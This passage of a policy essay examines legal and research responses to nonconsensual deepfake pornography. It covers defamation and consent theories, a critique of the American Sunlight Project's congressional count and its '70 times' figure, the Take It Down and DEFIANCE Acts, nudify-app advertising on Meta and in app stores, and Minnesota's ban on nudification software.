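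George disagrees about the label. In George's view, viewers learn from the word "fake" only how someone made the video, while the realistic images still purport to reveal the woman's private sex life. George also argues that the realism rules out treating the video as parody. This explains well why a labelled video can still hurt, but it is less convincing as defamation law, because a viewer who knows the scene never took place has not received a false statement of fact. On the more common view, Jankowicz would probably have lost a defamation case against the original uploader, even if she had known his name and address.

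A defamation claim can be difficult even when the fake is unlabelled. Some judges have refused to treat a false claim that someone is gay as defamatory, because they did not want to endorse the prejudice behind it. A judge could similarly reason that nobody should think less of a woman for appearing in pornography. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* warns that this approach would hurt victims, whose reputations suffer whether or not the community's attitudes are fair.

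### Deception or consent

Jankowicz's complaint was mainly about consent, whereas defamation law protects a person's reputation against lies. She told PBS that she did not believe it was art "to put somebody in an image that they have not consented to". Aasha Shaik, whom George cites as an opponent of the defamation approach, argues that it misses the actual point, "which is the violation of consent". The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles told Lawfare that one of the main harms is the use of someone's likeness in sexual content without their consent. Mahr sees this as the central harm, and Goodyear (2026) treats deepfakes more generally as a threat to human dignity.

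This fits Jankowicz's case better. It also explains why labelling a video as fake is no defence, since the maker still made it without permission.

A ban on labelled deepfakes is harder to reconcile with free speech than a law against lies that damage reputations, which has long precedent. Labelled deepfakes mislead nobody, so the ban's supporters have to defend it as a protection of sexual privacy, as they do with bans on sharing real intimate images. They also have to define its limits. According to Scientific American, the American Civil Liberties Union has warned that broad rules on deepfakes could catch journalists who report on them and satirists who use them. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* later raised a similar objection to a 2025 federal law, using examples such as a fabricated image that someone messages to friends. Legislators can answer such concerns with narrow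 definitions and exceptions for reporting and satire, but these would not satisfy Knapp, who objects to any penalty.

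## From one case to counts and laws, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, the group Jankowicz runs, published a count of members of Congress whose names appeared on deepfake pornography sites. Jankowicz used the count to press for two federal bills. One became law in 2025, but the House had still not voted on the other in early December 2026.

### The count of Congress

ASP's researchers found 11 sites by googling phrases such as "deepfake porn" and "deepfake congress". They built a custom search engine for those sites and looked up each member of Congress by formal name, abbreviation and nickname, according to USA Today's *Women lawmakers 70 times more likely to be victims of deepfake porn* (2024). The searches returned 35,239 mentions of 26 members, 25 of them women. The 25 women made up nearly 16 percent of the women in Congress, The Markup reported, while ASP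 put the rate for men at one in 386. Party and home state made no difference, and older members were slightly less likely to appear.

A mention is a search hit for a name, not a video. One video can produce several hits if the name appears in its title, its tags and a list of related clips. The total averages about 1,350 mentions per member, so the number of separate videos could be far smaller. The American Sunlight Project's announcement, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, blurs this distinction by referring to "tens of thousands of pieces" of deepfake sexual abuse.

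The number of members is more reliable than the number of mentions, but it has weaknesses too. The researchers warned that common names could produce false matches. Searching in quotation marks reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. They would probably affect women more, because most people named on these sites are women. ASP sensibly withheld the 26 names to avoid encouraging searches, but this means outsiders cannot check them.

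The most quoted result was that women in Congress were 70 times more likely than men to appear. The published rates give a ratio of about 61, and ASP's announcement includes no calculation. The 70 is most likely a ratio of odds, which statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes commonly produce. Odds divide the members who appeared by those who did not, rather than by all members. "Nearly 16 percent" implies about 157 women, so the odds were about 25 to 132 for women and 1 to 385 for men, a ratio of about 73. If ASP used odds, "70 times more likely" is a loose description of the result.

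Both ratios depend on a count of one man. If the search had found a second, the ratio of the rates would have fallen from 61 to about 31. It is safer to report the finding as "twenty-five women and one man".

### The disappearing videos

ASP told the affected offices what it had found. The Hill's *Dozens of lawmakers victims of sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) reports that within 48 hours, all the material on 14 members was gone, as was most or all of the material on another nine, although the names of those nine remained on landing or search pages. Jankowicz's own copyright claim had not stopped her videos from spreading.

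ASP could not explain the removals. It listed cease-and-desist letters, copyright claims and other contact with the sites as possible causes, and said the timing "may be coincidental", though coincidence seems unlikely for so many people in two days. ASP still concluded that the episode showed "a large disparity of privilege" between members of Congress and other women. That is plausible, since few women have a congressional office to write letters for them, but ASP did not know who had asked for the removals and did not test how the sites treated requests from anyone else.

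Jankowicz hoped that members of Congress would act once they saw that the abuse was "affecting their own colleagues". She told The Markup that it would be "a dereliction of duty" for Congress to end its session without passing at least one of the two bills. She also repeated her essay's main complaint, that the abuse was "not a future harm". When the session ended in January 2025, neither bill had become law.

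She also extended the case beyond women in public life, saying in ASP's announcement that most targets were private citizens, some of them children, who often lacked the means to repair the damage. A search for the names of about 535 politicians cannot show that, but her claim fits the reports of deepfakes in American high schools that The Markup mentions.

### The claim about 83 congresswomen

In November 2026, the advocacy site YAC News put the number of targeted congresswomen at 83 in a headline over *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media*, an article by a writer using the name OpDeathEaters (2026). The number comes from Paris Hilton, the media personality and businesswoman, who announced it at the Capitol on 17 November while campaigning for the second bill. She said her team had checked 156 women in Congress and that 83 "have sexual deepfakes online right now".

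The article presents this as a more than threefold rise from ASP's 25. That comparison holds only if Hilton's team searched similar sites and ruled out false matches in a similar way. There was also a congressional election between the two counts, so they cover partly different women. The true number may well have risen, since the tools became cheaper and easier to use, but 83 is a campaign's own figure and cannot establish the size of the increase.

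### Legislators in eight democracies

ASP's Benjamin Shultz has since applied the method abroad. In a study separate from his audit of parliaments in the European Union, he searched about two dozen deepfake sites for the names of roughly 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. In the preliminary results, sex was again by far the strongest predictor of whether a name appeared, while age, seniority and migration background predicted little. The full findings are due at the end of 2026.

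Shultz also found that legislators were "meaningfully less likely" to appear in countries with explicit laws against this abuse. He takes this as a sign that bans deter people, though he calls the effect mild.

The comparison cannot show that, because it covers 2,200 people but only eight countries, and the laws differ by country, not by legislator. Countries with bans may have less famous politicians, or languages that fewer users of these sites speak. The makers may also live in other countries, where the ban does little to deter them, and may choose their targets from the politicians they see in the news.

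Even if the laws did cause the difference, deterrence is only one possible explanation. A ban might also help victims get videos removed, so a later name search would find fewer. A stronger test would track the same countries before and after they passed a ban and compare them with countries that passed none over the same years. It would also record when each video first appeared, to help distinguish deterrence from removal.

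### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, the Washington Examiner reported. The Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish a real or fabricated intimate image of an adult without that person's consent, if the publisher intends to cause harm or does cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or longer when the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

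The words "or does cause it" mean that prosecutors don't have to prove the motive that many state laws required. Psychological, financial or reputational harm is enough. But the crime is publishing the deepfake, so someone who makes one and keeps it private does not commit it.

The second part of the Act requires websites and apps that host material from their users to give people a way to report intimate images, and to remove a reported image and copies of it within 48 hours. A victim whose request goes unanswered can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, through a dedicated website, according to agency advice published by the Hays Post (*FTC*, 2026). Platforms had a year to prepare. The FTC began enforcing the rule in May 2026 and promptly sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported.

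Jankowicz had asked little of platforms in 2023, but by late 2024 ASP was promoting a bipartisan congressional letter about technology companies' role in deepfake pornography. Critics of the removal rule worry that platforms have a reason to delete lawful material as well, because they have only two days to judge a complaint and risk a penalty only if they leave the image up.

### The DEFIANCE Act

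The other bill, the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act, would let victims sue in federal court. It would expand the right that Congress created in 2022 for real intimate images. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks lawmakers' positions on the bill, summarises who could be a defendant:

- anyone who knowingly made the deepfake;
- anyone who knowingly shared it, or held it intending to share it;
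- anyone who requested and received it.

The victim would have to show that the defendant knew she had not consented, or recklessly ignored the possibility. She could then claim a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Instead, she could claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. Courts could add punitive damages and legal fees, order the deletion of the images and let her sue under a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue from discovering the deepfake, or from turning 18 if that came later.

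Under the bill, labelling the video as fake would not be a defence, though it usually is in defamation law. This follows Jankowicz's argument about consent and conflicts with Knapp's objection.

The Senate has passed versions of the bill twice. The first, passed in July 2024, expired with that Congress. The second passed by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, during a scandal over X's chatbot Grok. *Sexual Exploitation is Exploding via Artificial Intelligence; Congress Needs to Act* (2026), a statement by the anti-exploitation group NCOSE, said that people had used Grok to create tens of thousands of sexualised images of women without their consent.

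The House had not voted by 2 December 2026. Its own version has been in the Judiciary Committee since May 2025. Jim Jordan, who subpoenaed Jankowicz in 2023 over the Disinformation Governance Board, chairs the committee. Hilton appealed to him and to the House leadership by name in November. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) described the bill as stalled that month. The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless the House passes it first.

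Open opposition to the bill is hard to find. Semblen lists eight members of Congress who have stated their support, none who have stated opposition, and 525 who are not on record. OpenAI has endorsed the bill, as has the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that expected it to have minimal effect on valuable speech. The main recorded criticism came in 2024 from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, who said that under the earlier version, platforms making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. The requirement of knowledge or recklessness answers much of this criticism, since a company that removes a video when it learns of it has not knowingly shared it. But the requirement would not stop people from filing weak claims that companies must pay lawyers to answer.

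### What the two measures would do for Jankowicz

Prosecutors cannot use the Take It Down Act against the unknown person who uploaded the videos Jankowicz found in 2023, because the Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal at the time. Anyone who has reposted the videos since May 2025 could be guilty under the Act. Investigators with the power to demand records would then search for that person, whereas a victim who sues has to pay lawyers to do that.

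The Act covers a fabricated image only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from a real one. A realistic face-swap meets that test, but a defendant could still argue that a prominent "fake" notice within the video takes it outside the definition. The DEFIANCE Act expressly rules out that argument.

The removal rule is more immediately useful to her. It applies to sites that regularly carry nonconsensual intimate images, including small or obscure sites that specialize in deepfakes. Jankowicz could demand removal without proving who made the videos or who owns the copyright. But an anonymous operator abroad may ignore her and the FTC, and she would have to send a new request to every other site where a copy appeared. The rule will work best on large companies with American offices, which have never been the main hosts of this material.

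The DEFIANCE Act would remove a different obstacle by letting her claim a fixed sum without proving that the videos lost her a job or income. Identifying the maker would still be a problem, but she could sue more people, including those who commissioned or reposted the videos, and any of them might have hidden their identity less carefully than the maker did. Unless Congress made the law retroactive, though, she could probably sue them only for what they did after it took effect.

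MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025, about two weeks before Trump signed the Take It Down Act and a year before the removal rule took effect. Its closing notice cited the withdrawal of a critical service provider and a loss of data. A private company may have done more to shut the site down than any court, although users could take their files elsewhere.

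There is also no evidence that Jankowicz's essay led to either measure. Overton quoted it to a House subcommittee, but neither measure is the Morelle bill that Jankowicz had probably supported. ASP's study had a more direct connection, since ASP used it to urge Congress to pass such bills while they were pending, but it came out after the Senate had approved both.

### Advertisements and app stores

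Both federal measures deal with images and the people who spread them, but neither bans the software used to make deepfakes. ASP has worked with Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, to count advertisements for nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram.

Meta, which owns both platforms, announced on 11 June 2025 that it had new technology for detecting these ads. The Next Web (2026) reports that in the following three months the researchers found another 4,215. According to Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*, these ads promoted 15 services and reached 359,547 users in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Meta deleted many before the researchers contacted it, but 163 were still running shortly before publication. After Meta blocked ads for one website, the researchers found that its operator had already run 330 more through other pages and accounts.

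These figures are more reliable than the count of mentions in Congress because each ad is a separate record in Meta's public library. They are also a minimum, since the researchers could count only the ads they found.

European law requires large platforms to show who paid for an ad and who benefits from it. Some of these advertisers entered names such as "ddd" and "111", and Meta accepted them. Disclosures for ads shown in Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate, and Shultz used them to trace most of the advertisers to Southeast Asia. He concludes that either Meta deliberately tolerated the false European entries or the rules in Singapore and Taiwan are easier to enforce. Meta may also have been careless.

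A later count suggests that the problem persists. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) found 11,336 such ads since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of them, but they could have reached users before then. More than half of the ads, 5,909, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to the company.

The app stores have the same weakness. For *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched Apple's and Google's stores for terms such as "nudify", "undress" and "face swap" and tested the top ten results for each, using AI-generated photos of women who do not exist. Of the 46 apps in Apple's store, 18 could alter a photo to show a woman undressed or scantily clad, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's. Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps and suggested search terms that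 led to more of them. After the group and Bloomberg News contacted the companies, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

The group reports that the apps it identified had 483 million downloads. Many are general photo editors or face-swap tools that also allow users to make fake nudes, so the total doesn't measure how many people wanted them. One described itself as a fashion editor. These other uses make the apps harder to regulate than DeepNude was in 2019, because DeepNude had only one use.

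Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, whose work 404 Media covered, argue that removing images is not enough and that search engines and other services should make the tools harder to find. Similarly, Shultz wants app stores, web hosts and advertising networks to stop serving products whose main purpose is abuse. Shultz quotes Jankowicz, who calls the present approach "Whack-A-Troll".

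### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota has gone further and banned nudification technology itself. The case for a ban is clearest when nobody shares the images. OpDeathEaters describes Molly Kelley, a Minnesota law student who learned that a family friend had made sexual deepfakes of her and about 80 other women. As far as she knew, he had broken no law. Unlike Jankowicz, Kelley knew who was responsible, but the Take It Down Act would not have helped her unless he shared the images.

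In July 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the ban, claiming that it violates the First Amendment. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks the company is probably right, although he condemns both nudify apps and Grok's role in producing sexualised images. He compares the ban with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The state's highest court upheld that law in 2020 under strict scrutiny, a test requiring a restriction on speech to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The law passed because it covered only intentional sharing without consent and exempted journalism, medicine, research and other legitimate uses. Masnick considers the new ban far too broad to pass the same test.

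The older decision helps the federal measures, which also depend on a lack of consent. A ban on software is harder to defend, because an adult can edit her own photograph with the same program that a man uses to make fake nude images of his colleagues. Minnesota could limit its law to products built or sold mainly for abuse, as Shultz proposes for app stores. That would make the law more likely to survive in court, but it would not cover many of the ordinary photo editors that the Tech Transparency Project used to make nude images of fictional women.
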